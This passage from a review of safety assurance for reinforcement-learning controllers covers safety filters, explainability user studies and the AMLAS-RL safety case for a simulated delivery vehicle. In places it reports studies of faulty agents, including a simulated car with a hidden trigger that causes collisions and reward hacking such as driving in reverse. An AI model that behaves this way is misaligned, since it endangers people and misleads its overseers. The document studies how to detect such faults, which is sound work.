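Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with only a filter did worse than an agent trained without any protection. Like Phan and colleagues' pendulum policy, it had never experienced the results of its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues recommend combining the filter with a reward that penalises commands the filter would have to change. Most of the benefit seems to come from the reward, since adding the filter raised the agent's unfiltered success rate by less than one percentage point. The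 filter helped more when the simulated motion was disturbed at random, raising the success rate from 87.6% to 91.7%. It also kept the agent safe during training.

They then ran policies trained this way on a real humanoid robot without any filter. The robot walked round obstacles even when its operators commanded it to walk into them, and climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. They left out the filter partly because the robot's noisy estimates of its own state make explicit filters hard to use, but doing so gives up the guarantee. In the simulated task, removing the filter from the best agent raised its failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

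*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that an agent's dependence on the filter is harmless as long as the filter stays on. Keeping it on is the right default for a delivery vehicle or an aircraft, but the filter must then be at least as reliable as the safety case requires the whole system to be. A sensor fault or software crash that disables the filter would leave the machine to an agent that has never had to avoid danger by itself. Developers should therefore measure how the agent performs in simulation with the filter off, even if they never intend to use it that way. They should also record how often the filter intervenes in service. If a vehicle goes from needing one correction per mission to needing ten, the filter may still be preventing every accident, but either the policy or its surroundings have changed, and the team has time to find out which.

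## Explaining what a learned controller does

An increase in filter corrections shows that something has changed, but not what. To find the cause, a team has to know why the policy chooses its commands, but the network contains only numerical weights. Researchers in explainable RL try to present a policy's choices in a form people can follow, such as a chart, a video or a list of rules. To be useful for safety, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning it matches what the policy does, and it has to help someone make a better decision.

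### Who needs an explanation

| Person | Decision | What would help | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to change in the reward, training or simulator | The cause of a fault | Days |
| Assessor | Whether the evidence supports the safety claims | Behaviour and assumptions that the tests missed | Weeks |
| Operator | Whether to stop the vehicle | A clear sign that it is about to do something wrong | Seconds |
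| Accident investigator | What caused the accident and whether it could happen again | The recorded inputs, and the effect of changing them | Months |

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, point out that people with different needs judge explanations by different criteria. Most current methods suit developers best. If the controller is frozen, an investigator should be able to reproduce its decision by running it again on the recorded inputs. Changing one input at a time then shows which ones mattered. This works only if the vehicle stored its inputs, the policy version and any random numbers it used.

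### One turn explained in four ways

Suppose the delivery vehicle is approaching its goal, with an unsafe zone ahead on the left and the obstacle ahead on the right. It could drive through the zone or squeeze past the obstacle, and it turns towards the obstacle. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Reward decomposition splits the expected return $Q(s,a)$ of an action into one part for each term $c$ in the reward, and then compares the two actions part by part:

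$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a),\qquad \Delta_c=Q_c(s,\text{right})-Q_c(s,\text{left}).$$

| Part of the reward | Right, past the obstacle | Left, through the zone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress to the goal | 5.8 | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| Time in unsafe zones | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Collision | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

If we ignore discounting, the vehicle accepts an 8% chance of a collision to avoid 15 steps in the zone. Its safety requirements allow 20 such steps, but an 8% risk on one turn uses up most of the 10% allowed for the whole mission. A developer can see at once that the zone penalty is too high compared with the collision penalty. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) presents these parts as a set of bars for each action.

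*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the parts add up to the total if all of them are calculated for the same policy, so developers can compare the sum with a total that they learned separately. The two can match even when the parts are wrong, because an error in the collision part could cancel one in the progress part. A safer check is to simulate several hundred runs from this state with each turn and count the collisions. In this vehicle, the parts describe the critic's predictions but the actor sets the wheel speeds, so the developers also have to check that the actor chooses the action with the higher total.

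A different approach compares the expected consequences of the two turns. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that simulates what follows from the policy's choice and from an alternative the user names, translates both results into concepts the user knows, and reports the differences. For the delivery vehicle, the explanation might be that turning right avoids 15 steps in an unsafe zone but takes slightly longer. To produce a single sequence of events, the method can follow the most probable result at every step. The most probable run past the obstacle contains no collision, so this explanation would leave out the main danger. A safety team should simulate many runs and report how often each outcome occurs.

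Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show the two outcomes side by side in a video. They force the agent to take its second-best action once and then let the policy continue for seven steps. They acknowledge that the policy can often undo a single action straight away, which would make the two outcomes look almost identical. Van der Waa and colleagues avoid this by making the alternative more attractive over several steps. Both methods run the policy itself, so their faithfulness depends mainly on the simulator. A team can compare the predicted results of right turns with real ones, but the vehicle rarely turns left, so the team would have to force left turns on a test track.

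A policy graph summarises behaviour over many missions. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups similar states and treats the policy as a Markov chain, in which the next group depends only on the current one. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the idea to cars, using manoeuvres such as "turning left" and eleven features described in words. Software builds such a graph by counting what happened in recorded runs. Suppose the delivery vehicle met the situation "zone on the left, obstacle on the right" 250 times. It turned right 225 times and collided in 18 of those turns, so the graph shows a 90% chance of a right turn and an 8% chance that a right turn leads to a collision.

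The grouping can hide the cases that matter most. If 150 of the right turns had a wide gap and led to three collisions, the other 75 had a narrow gap and led to 15, a collision rate of 20% compared with 8% for all right turns. The team can measure the graph's faithfulness by checking how often it predicts the policy's action in new runs. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) also describes surrogate agents that act according to the graph, so developers can compare their performance with the original policy's.

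The fourth method trains a readable model to imitate the policy. VIPER, one of the methods that Rachum and colleagues discuss, produces a decision tree. One branch for the delivery vehicle might be "if a zone is within a metre on the left and the gap on the right is wider than 0.3 metres, turn right". A reviewer could immediately question the 0.3 metres. The usual measure of faithfulness is how often the tree and the policy agree, but this can mislead. If only five of the 250 decisions in a mission are made close to the obstacle, a tree that disagrees with the policy on all five and matches it on the rest still scores 98%. Developers should report agreement separately for dangerous states. They can also let the tree drive the vehicle in place of the network, which makes the explanation exact, but the tree may drive worse and needs its own tests.

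### Adding risk to the explanation

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt to combine explanation and safety. It takes an already trained policy and trains one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future safety cost. It then draws a policy graph and labels each group of states with the average of each prediction. If a separate safety policy can override the main one, the graph also labels each action as a task decision or a safety decision.

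They used the graph to attack a simulated navigation agent by forcing bad actions in the states with the highest predicted risk. At a 50% attack rate, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. They then added a shield that switches to a safety policy when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, which made the agent much safer. However, the shield uses the risk critic directly, so it would work without the graph.

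The graphs were not very faithful. They predicted 63% of the undisturbed agent's actions, 43% for the agent under attack, and only 32% to 34% for three agents with added safety methods. The error in the risk estimates ranged from 33% to 63%. The paper's introduction reports an error of less than 33.5%, which is true for only one of the five agents.

Shefin and colleagues also tested the explanations on 270 people. Each person saw either the critics' predictions, a plain graph or the combined xSRL graph, and answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it would do so, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They also chose the safer of two agents. The last column averages the results for the three safety methods.

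| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Plain graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL was the most effective method. For protected agents, it beat the plain graph by ten answers out of 270, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good. For unprotected agents, where noticing danger matters most, it had no lead. The printed figures also conflict, because the plain graph's separate results for the three protected agents average 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%. If the separate results are right, xSRL's lead is much larger. Every participant received an explanation and watched videos of the agent succeeding and failing, so the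 study cannot show how much the explanations helped.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

The clearest recent evidence that they do comes from Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained agents to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional game, then moved, blocked or removed objects so that the agents failed. All 70 participants watched the failures, and a randomly chosen 37 also saw generated images of surroundings in which the agent would have acted correctly. This group identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others and about 6% for guessing.

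The effect is large, but the task suited the method. The agents had memorised fixed layouts, so comparing the generated image with the real scene almost revealed the answer. Participants who saw the images also reported more trust, even though the agent had failed in every scenario. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure. A delivery vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second would cover more than 400 metres in that time, so this kind of explanation suits developers and investigators but is too slow for an operator who must decide whether to stop the vehicle.

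Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found much weaker effects. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals, one of which was to lose lives as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
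| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the image that influenced the action | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

Only the video beat guessing for every goal. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose, because it was the only one with negative rewards. Even with the video, people recognised that agent in just 45 of 100 answers. This is worrying for safety, because seeking its own destruction ought to be among the easiest faults to spot in an agent.

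People may understand a controller better when they can investigate its behaviour themselves. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) let participants search recorded runs of a simulated car, for example for clips that start in one lane and end in another. The car drove normally until it was in a certain position relative to another car, and then tried to cause collisions. Four of the eight participants who could search found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection of clips. These groups are too small to show that searching works better. The interviews are more informative, because people with the fixed clips complained that they could not check their ideas, and three of them abandoned the correct answer.

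Other results are mixed. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment in which images of altered situations raised the share of people who identified a game-playing agent's flaw from 57% to 90%. *ACTER* (2024) reports that showing non-experts which actions would have prevented a simulated car crash did not help them diagnose or correct the failure. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes such counterfactual methods for RL as limited to simplified environments like grids and Atari games. The highway simulator in the search experiment, which represents cars as coloured rectangles, is only slightly more realistic.

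Rachum and colleagues propose a more practical test. An AI coding agent would receive a deliberately broken RL agent and an explanation method, and try to repair the fault. If $P$ is the agent's performance, the repair scores

$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{broken}}}.$$

If a fault cuts the delivery vehicle's success rate from 80% to 40% and the repair raises it to 70%, the score is 0.75. The coding agent would also attempt the repair without an explanation. If that attempt raised the rate to 76%, a score of 0.9, the explanation made the repair worse. Rachum and colleagues predict that explanations will do so for at least one combination of method and fault, but they have not yet run the test. A method that helps a coding agent may still not help a person.

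### Plausible explanations that are wrong

Explanations can raise confidence without improving understanding. When Towers and colleagues showed people the map of influential image areas, they rated 47% of their answers "confident" or "very confident". Only 24% of those answers were correct, about the same as guessing.

User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In the side-by-side video study, 115 people judged which rewards a simulated car's policy valued more. Those who saw both the videos and the reward bars were right 64% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw only ordinary clips of the car. Yet satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and in a second experiment 53% of participants ranked the combination last. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*,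 argue that such ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it works. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human judgement can reward persuasiveness. It measures fidelity and stability instead, but these cannot show whether anybody understands the explanation.

An explanation can predict behaviour well and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the unsafe zones in a warehouse have shiny barriers, and the delivery vehicle's policy turns right whenever a reflection interferes with its left obstacle sensor. Suppose also that a decision tree indicates that the vehicle turns right to avoid unsafe zones. The tree's predictions will be correct on almost every mission until somebody puts a shiny door where there is no zone. Rachum and colleagues expect explanations to do the most harm in cases like this, when they direct a developer to a real symptom instead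 of the cause.

A developer can test the stated reason by removing it from the simulator. If the vehicle still turns right with the zone deleted and everything else unchanged, the zone was not the reason. This test is especially important for explanations written by language models, which can include convincing but made-up details. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 29 people tried to spot such details and predict an agent's next move.

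### Does assurance need explanations?

Shefin and colleagues argue that safety in RL is "intrinsically tied to explainability and transparency". Imrie and colleagues also regard the opacity of neural networks as a concern in safety-critical uses, but the main outputs they list for their safety argument do not include an explanation of the policy. They list requirements, plans, logs, and test and verification results.

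There is a good argument for leaving explanations out of safety assurance, because backup controllers, filters and proofs do not depend on anyone understanding the policy. If a filter reliably keeps the vehicle away from an obstacle, an assessor learns little about the collision risk from knowing why the policy would have turned right. An unfaithful explanation might even distract the assessor from stronger evidence.

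This argument fails for hazards that nobody has identified, such as a vehicle that makes every trip in reverse. A policy graph that included the direction of travel would reveal the problem, and so would watching the vehicle. Explanations can also expose a hidden assumption behind the test results. If the policy steers by a painted line that the next warehouse does not have, thousands of missions without a failure may be weak evidence that it will be safe there.

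The same tool can also provide both explanation and proof. Yang and colleagues' framework, which alternates between training and verification, uses its verifier to calculate how strongly each input can affect the policy's output, then uses the result to adjust the reward before the next round of training. For the delivery vehicle, this calculation could show that a small error in one distance sensor changes the wheel speeds far more than the same error in another, so the team would know which sensor to test or duplicate first.

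A safety case doesn't need an explanation for a claim that tests, proofs or filters already support well. But the team also needs to find hazards and assumptions it has missed, and even an imperfect explanation can help, because the team can check each suspected problem separately. If the team uses an explanation as evidence, it should report how faithful the explanation is to the controller in dangerous states, and what happened when the team removed the stated cause.

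## A safety case worked through for a delivery vehicle

Tests, proofs, monitors and filters can supply the evidence that Bragg and Habli's argument lacks, but a team still has to decide which evidence supports which claim, and when to collect it. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this purpose. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages. At each stage, the team produces documents and test results, known as artefacts, and uses them to fill in a ready-made GSN diagram. The completed diagrams together form the safety case for the learned component.

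AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning. Paterson and colleagues list RL as further work, although Festor and colleagues had already applied the method to the AI Clinician. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted it to RL as AMLAS-RL, using the delivery vehicle as their example. In the same year, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) proposed a separate framework, SAFE-RL, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, because they also found safety cases for RL components hard to construct.

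| Stage | What the team has to show | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which system requirements the learned component must meet, and where | Three requirements |
| 2. Requirements | That the component's own requirements keep the intent of the system's | The same three, unchanged |
| 3. Data | That the training and test data are suitable | A training plan and two test plans |
| 4. Learning | That the development process and the chosen policy are adequate | One policy, 1,000 internal trials |
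| 5. Verification | That the policy meets its requirements in tests its developers did not see | 750 trials and a Markov chain built from 5,000 more |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold in the complete system | Described but not carried out |

### Three requirements

In Stage 1, Imrie and colleagues give the vehicle these requirements:

- It must reach its destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
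- It must not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 time steps.
- It must collide with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The collision requirement is worded less clearly. The vehicle must avoid the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1", which could mean avoiding collisions only one time in ten. The rest of the paper makes the intended meaning clear, but a tester should be able to understand the requirement on its own.

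A tester could read the zone requirement as a limit on each separate visit to a zone, but the hazard review found that a cumulative total of about 20 steps could put the cargo at substantial risk. The requirement also doesn't give an acceptable probability of exceeding the limit. No number of trials can show that the vehicle will never exceed it, so the team would have to state how often it can accept a longer exposure.

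Stage 2 turns these into requirements for the learned component. With supervised learning, this can take a lot of work. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. They translate this and two related requirements into a minimum score on a standard measure for image detectors, and then have to show that a detector with that score meets the original requirements. The delivery vehicle's policy has complete control of the vehicle, so the vehicle's requirements apply to it unchanged, with no risk of error in translating them.

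However, AMLAS expects at least one requirement on robustness, meaning good performance when inputs differ somewhat from those in training. The stop-sign detector, for example, must keep its score in rain, fog and glare. The delivery vehicle has no robustness requirement. One could be that all three limits still hold when a range sensor is wrong by five centimetres or a wheel slips. The omission also affects the later stages, because the team derives its test plans from the requirements. None of the tests described includes a faulty sensor.

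### Plans in place of a dataset

For supervised learning, AMLAS assesses the dataset for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. An RL agent has no such dataset, so Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL assesses the simulator and three plans instead. Balance, for instance, means that the agent visits important states often enough during training.

Each of the initial 500 training episodes ends when the vehicle arrives, collides or reaches 500 steps. The step limit is twice as long as the vehicle's energy would last, to give it more time to explore. The internal test plan consists of 1,000 random trials, each of which ends when the vehicle arrives, collides or runs out of energy.

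A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it. The plan has 500 more random trials and 250 in which the vehicle starts only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Another 5,000 trials supply data for a Markov chain of the vehicle's states. Paterson and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberately difficult testing, using realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, even if those cases are more common in the tests than in use.

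### The reward and the policy's inputs

In Stage 4 the developers train the policy with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. With the sign error in the printed formula corrected, the reward is

$$R_t=\beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t)-c_t,\qquad c_t=\begin{cases}10 & \text{after a collision}\\ 0.1 & \text{in an unsafe zone}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$D_t$ is the distance to the goal. The paper calls $\beta$ a discount factor, but it acts as a scaling constant that sets how many points each metre of progress earns. The paper does not give the value of $\beta$, which a reviewer needs to judge how much risk the reward encourages.

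The reward does not fully match the requirements. The penalty for the 21st step in a zone is 0.1 points, the same as for the first, although the 21st breaks the requirement. The formula also has no bonus for arriving and no term for energy. A vehicle that starts two metres from the goal and stops 20 centimetres short of it receives 90% of the available progress reward even though it has failed its mission.

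The policy's inputs make this worse because they consist of the 48 range readings, which include neither the remaining energy nor the number of steps already spent in zones. The vehicle therefore cannot hurry when its energy is low or behave differently after 19 steps in the zones than after two. The developers could add both numbers to the inputs, much as Jia and colleagues added the latest change in dose for the sepsis policy.

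The developers tracked the cumulative numbers of arrivals and collisions during training. Arrivals increased much faster than collisions, and the developers went on to testing. The table gives the test and model-checking results from Stages 4 and 5. The last row follows from the others, since every trial ends in one of three ways.

| Result | Internal test | Random verification trials | Trials starting near the obstacle | Markov chain |
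|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | Built from 5,000 |
| Reached the goal with energy left | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average energy left after a successful mission | 161 units | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of energy | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

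According to Imrie and colleagues, the internal test indicates that the policy satisfies the requirements, and the verification results agree except when the vehicle starts near the obstacle.

### Checking the figures

The 60.2% success rate is too close to the 60% limit to support that conclusion. If the true rate were 59%, the vehicle would succeed in at least 602 of 1,000 trials about 23% of the time. With 95% confidence, the result shows only that the true rate is above about 57.6%. The team would have needed about 626 successes to establish 60%. Adding the other random trials does not establish it either, because the lower bound for all 6,500 together is about 59.4%. If the true rate really is 60.2%, it would take about 160,000 trials to show that it exceeds 60%. That may be possible in a simulator, but improving the policy would be a better use of the time.

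The zone results are weaker evidence still, because a mission can spend more than 20 steps in the zones even if the average is below 20, and a rough estimate suggests that many did. Successful missions ended with 161 units of energy left on average, so they took about 89 steps, while those that ran out of energy took 250. If collisions also happened after 89 steps on average, and the vehicle spent the same share of every kind of mission in the zones, the missions that ran out of energy would average about 28 steps there and the others about 10. The real figures may be quite different, but the developers could count the violations directly if they recorded zone time in the tests, as the plan has them do in every training episode.

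Even that count of steps in the zones could be too low, because it stops when the vehicle runs out of energy and the trial ends. If the vehicle is inside a zone at that point, its cargo stays there until somebody fetches it. This could affect up to a third of missions, so the team should record where each vehicle ran out of energy.

The collision results are the strongest. The internal test supports a true collision rate of at most about 9.1%, and the random verification trials support at most 7.4%, both within the 10% limit. But the reported rate of 7.56% cannot come from exactly 1,000 trials, since that would mean 75.6 collisions. Both this rate and the success rate would fit 2,500 trials, with 189 collisions and 1,505 arrivals. The developers may have run more trials than they planned, or miscalculated. The requirement probably holds either way, but an assessor who cannot reproduce one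 figure from the records has less reason to trust the others.

### What the Markov chain adds

To build the chain, the verifiers reduce each moment of a mission to four quantities: the vehicle's status, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They then estimate the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ from the trials. The simplest estimate is the number of moves from $i$ to $j$, $N_{ij}$, divided by the number of all moves out of $i$, $N_i$. The probability $x_i$ of eventually reaching the goal from state $i$ then satisfies

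$$x_i=\sum_j \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}\,x_j ,$$

where $x$ is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision or when the energy has run out. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, solves such equations and compares the answers with the requirements, which the verifiers write as formal properties.

Suppose 100 missions start far from the obstacle. Eighty go straight to the goal and 20 come close to the obstacle, of which 15 then reach the goal and five collide. The chain gives a success probability of $0.8+0.2\times 0.75=0.95$, the same as counting the 95 successful missions. The two results match for any chain that uses plain frequencies and starts from the same mix of states as the trials, because missions pass through each state in the same proportions and the same share reaches the goal. If the verifiers built their chain this way, then its 60.4% is the success rate of the 5,000 trials, which is useful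 as a larger sample but is not a separate confirmation by a formal method.

The chain is more useful for questions about particular states. In the example, a vehicle close to the obstacle has a 25% chance of colliding. The verifiers could also estimate the risk for a vehicle with little energy left, even if few trials started that way. These estimates depend on the four quantities being enough to predict what happens next, and those quantities do not include the vehicle's direction of travel. If ten of the 20 vehicles were facing the obstacle and all five collisions came from that group, the true risk would be 50% for those ten and zero for the rest, but the chain would give 25% for both groups.

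Imrie and colleagues say that a team should check whether such a simplified model still captures the important features of the system. They already have the data for a good check. They could use the chain to calculate how often a vehicle with full energy, 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, will collide, and compare the result with the 19 collisions in the 250 trials that started in that state.

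The formal properties need correcting too. The paper defines the status $m$ as 2 after a collision and 3 at the goal, but prints the main properties as

$$P(m=2)\ge 0.6,\qquad P(m=3)\le 0.1 .$$

As written, these properties require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported vehicle would fail both. The labels are evidently swapped, though judging by the results, the verifiers appear to have run the check with the correct ones. AMLAS calls for a written justification that the formal properties express the intent of the requirements, and anyone writing it carefully would probably have noticed the mistake.

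A third property calculates the average number of steps in unsafe zones but sets no limit on it, so PRISM cannot check whether the vehicle passes. The formula adds up these steps until the vehicle reaches the goal, which it fails to do in about 40% of missions. PRISM normally treats such a total as infinite if the vehicle may never reach the goal, so the reported 17.52 must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that stops at the end of each mission.

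All the chain's probabilities also come from the simulator. Imrie and colleagues assume it captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. If wheels never slip in the simulator, the chain has no transitions caused by slipping, and the model checker will calculate exact answers for a vehicle that cannot skid.

### Back to an earlier stage

In the trials that started near the obstacle, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the vehicle cannot satisfy the energy and zone requirements in this situation. They advise the team to return to Stage 3 and reconsider the training and test plans.

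The evidence is much stronger for the zone failure than for the success-rate failure. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would have 144 or fewer successes in 250 trials about 24% of the time, so the lower success rate could easily be chance. Chance cannot explain the zone result, because an average above 20 means that some missions exceeded the limit. Since no mission lasts longer than 250 steps, at least four of the 250 must have done so. The collision rate of 7.6% passes, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 11%.

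Starting near the obstacle increases the time spent in zones, possibly because the reward penalizes one collision as much as 100 steps in a zone. The vehicle may have learned to swerve away from the obstacle even if that takes it into a zone. The team could check this by watching the recorded missions before changing anything.

Even if the lower success rate were real, it might not violate the energy requirement. If the 60% is an average over all missions and only one in 100 starts this close to the obstacle, the effect is negligible. If the 60% applies wherever the vehicle may start, the policy fails. The requirement does not specify which, so the team may have to return to a stage before Stage 3.

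The obvious next step is to train on more starts near the obstacle. The developers would then know about the verifiers' difficult case, so the verifiers would need new ones. Finding them still depends largely on human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, 2025) presents a US Army-funded framework for evaluating RL. Its hazard analysis requires people to divide the task into subtasks by hand, and the paper leaves the active selection of disturbances for testing to future work.

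Imrie and colleagues do not report a second round, so they describe only what Stage 6 would involve if a later policy passed. The team would test complete deliveries, including what happens before and after the drive, and record the sequence of states before each failure. It would also look for reward hacking, such as driving everywhere in reverse. If the vehicle still collided or entered unsafe zones, the team could return to Stage 4 and add a shield that overrides the commands that cause this.

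Paterson and colleagues also repeat the verification tests on the machine that will run the network, because a small onboard computer may store the network's weights less precisely than the computer that trained it. They expect the team to keep reviewing the requirements once the system is in use. When hospitals began to use a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, its safety team discovered a hazard missing from the original analysis and returned to Stage 1. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

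### A safety case written afterwards

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) instead presents a safety case for an existing RL controller. Other researchers had trained the controller to drive a Quanser QCar, a small research car, across a four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars cross at the same time, some driving cautiously and others aggressively, and the controller has no information about which are which.

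The model for this work was *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and presents all 34 artefacts the method prescribes. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The QCar safety case has ten artefacts and three arguments, because Sivakumar used only Stages 1, 2 and 6. The thesis explains that the developers had already finished the work for Stages 3, 4 and 5.

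That is a reasonable explanation for the training stages, since a team can't plan training that is already over, though it could still document it. But it is a poor reason to leave out verification, because a finished controller is what an independent team needs for its tests. The developers' own tests cannot replace the independent ones. The delivery vehicle passed its developers' 1,000 trials but failed the verifiers' 250 difficult ones.

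The car must avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. As evidence that it does, the safety case cites the developers' published results for four scenarios, in which every car crossed safely. If each scenario ran once, four crossings without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at most 4% would take 74 crossings without a collision. The safety case also uses the same four scenarios to validate the requirements and to show that the controller works after installation in the car, but each claim should have separate evidence.

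The requirements don't limit acceleration, a gap that is easier to miss. The hazard analysis produced two goals, to prevent collisions and to prevent unintended acceleration. Sivakumar treats both as ways of avoiding collisions, and the requirements that follow are about slowing down and giving way. A car that suddenly sped up on an empty stretch of road would meet all of them.

The QCar has one advantage over the delivery vehicle in that its controller has driven real, though small, cars. It drove in only four scenarios in a controlled indoor area, but with real motors and sensors.

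### What AMLAS-RL secures and what it leaves to others

The main benefit of AMLAS-RL is traceability. A reviewer can follow the 20-step limit from the hazard review to the requirement, the reward, the test results and the model checker, and see where the limit turns into an average. Comparing successive artefacts in this way revealed most of the faults in the delivery vehicle's safety case. Somebody still has to read the artefacts critically, because the method does not find such faults by itself.

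Separate verifiers are just as valuable, for the reason the QCar illustrates. Planned iteration also helps, because a team that expects to go back has less reason to explain away a bad result. But each new round is another chance to pass by luck, so the safety case should include every round, and the team should decide beforehand how many trials it needs and what result counts as a pass. Under AMLAS, the team has to justify that its tests are sufficient, but AMLAS does not set a level of confidence.

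AMLAS also assumes that the system's requirements are correct, as its Stage 1 diagram states. This division of work is sensible, since the people who train a policy rarely know how much radiation the cargo can withstand or who will fetch a damaged vehicle. But a flawless AMLAS-RL safety case could still show that a vehicle meets a limit that is far too lenient. Paterson and colleagues say that a team must combine AMLAS with guidance on the safety of the whole system. They also regard defining precise measures for the requirements of learned components as an open problem.

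The largest gap is the lack of real-world evidence. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the delivery task with a physical robot after training it in simulation. If the robot collides in 5.8% of missions, as the Markov chain predicts, it would need about 280 missions for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its collision rate is below 10%. It would hit the obstacle about 16 times in those missions, and after each collision the operators might have to recover a damaged robot, which is the risk that the collision requirement was meant to limit.

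## Who decides that a learned controller is safe enough

AMLAS takes a system's requirements as given, so a team can complete every stage of the delivery vehicle's safety case without asking who chose the 10% collision limit. *GURU* argues that an AI must never decide what counts as safe, and that validated physics should decide instead. But physics can only determine whether a vehicle will stop before it reaches a pedestrian, not how much risk the pedestrian should have to bear or what other people must gain in return.

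### Four thresholds for one fleet of vans

British safety law requires people who create a risk to keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting every available safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains two other thresholds. Ministers must write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and the roads will become safer overall. A fourth kind is an absolute limit that applies whatever the alternatives are, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

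These thresholds can lead to different decisions. Suppose a city's delivery firms replace the drivers of 1,000 vans with a learned controller. In the invented numbers below, all injuries are equally severe. The second column shows an estimate of what would happen if every driver were sober, rested and attentive.

| Injuries per year | Present drivers | Careful and competent drivers | Learned controller | Learned controller, slower near crossings |
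|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 48 | 20 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 12 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 35 |

The controller halves total injuries but raises pedestrian injuries by ten a year. If 100,000 pedestrians share the risk equally, each one's yearly chance of injury rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 3,333. For each of the 40,000 people in vehicles, it falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. Slowing the vans near crossings would prevent 15 of the pedestrian injuries each year and cost £300,000 a year. If the city values preventing an injury at £50,000, the yearly benefit is £750,000.

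| Threshold | Controller as first designed | Slower near crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Net reduction in harm | Pass, 50 injuries instead of 100 | Pass, 35 instead of 100 |
| Competent human, all injuries | Pass, 50 against 60 | Pass, 35 against 60 |
| Competent human, pedestrians only | Fail, 30 against 12 | Fail, 15 against 12 |
| Absolute limit of 1 in 1,000 per person | Pass | Pass |
| Absolute limit of 1 in 4,000 per pedestrian | Fail, 1 in 3,333 | Pass, 1 in 6,667 |
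| ALARP | Fail, because a cheap measure is missing | Pass, if no other such measure remains |

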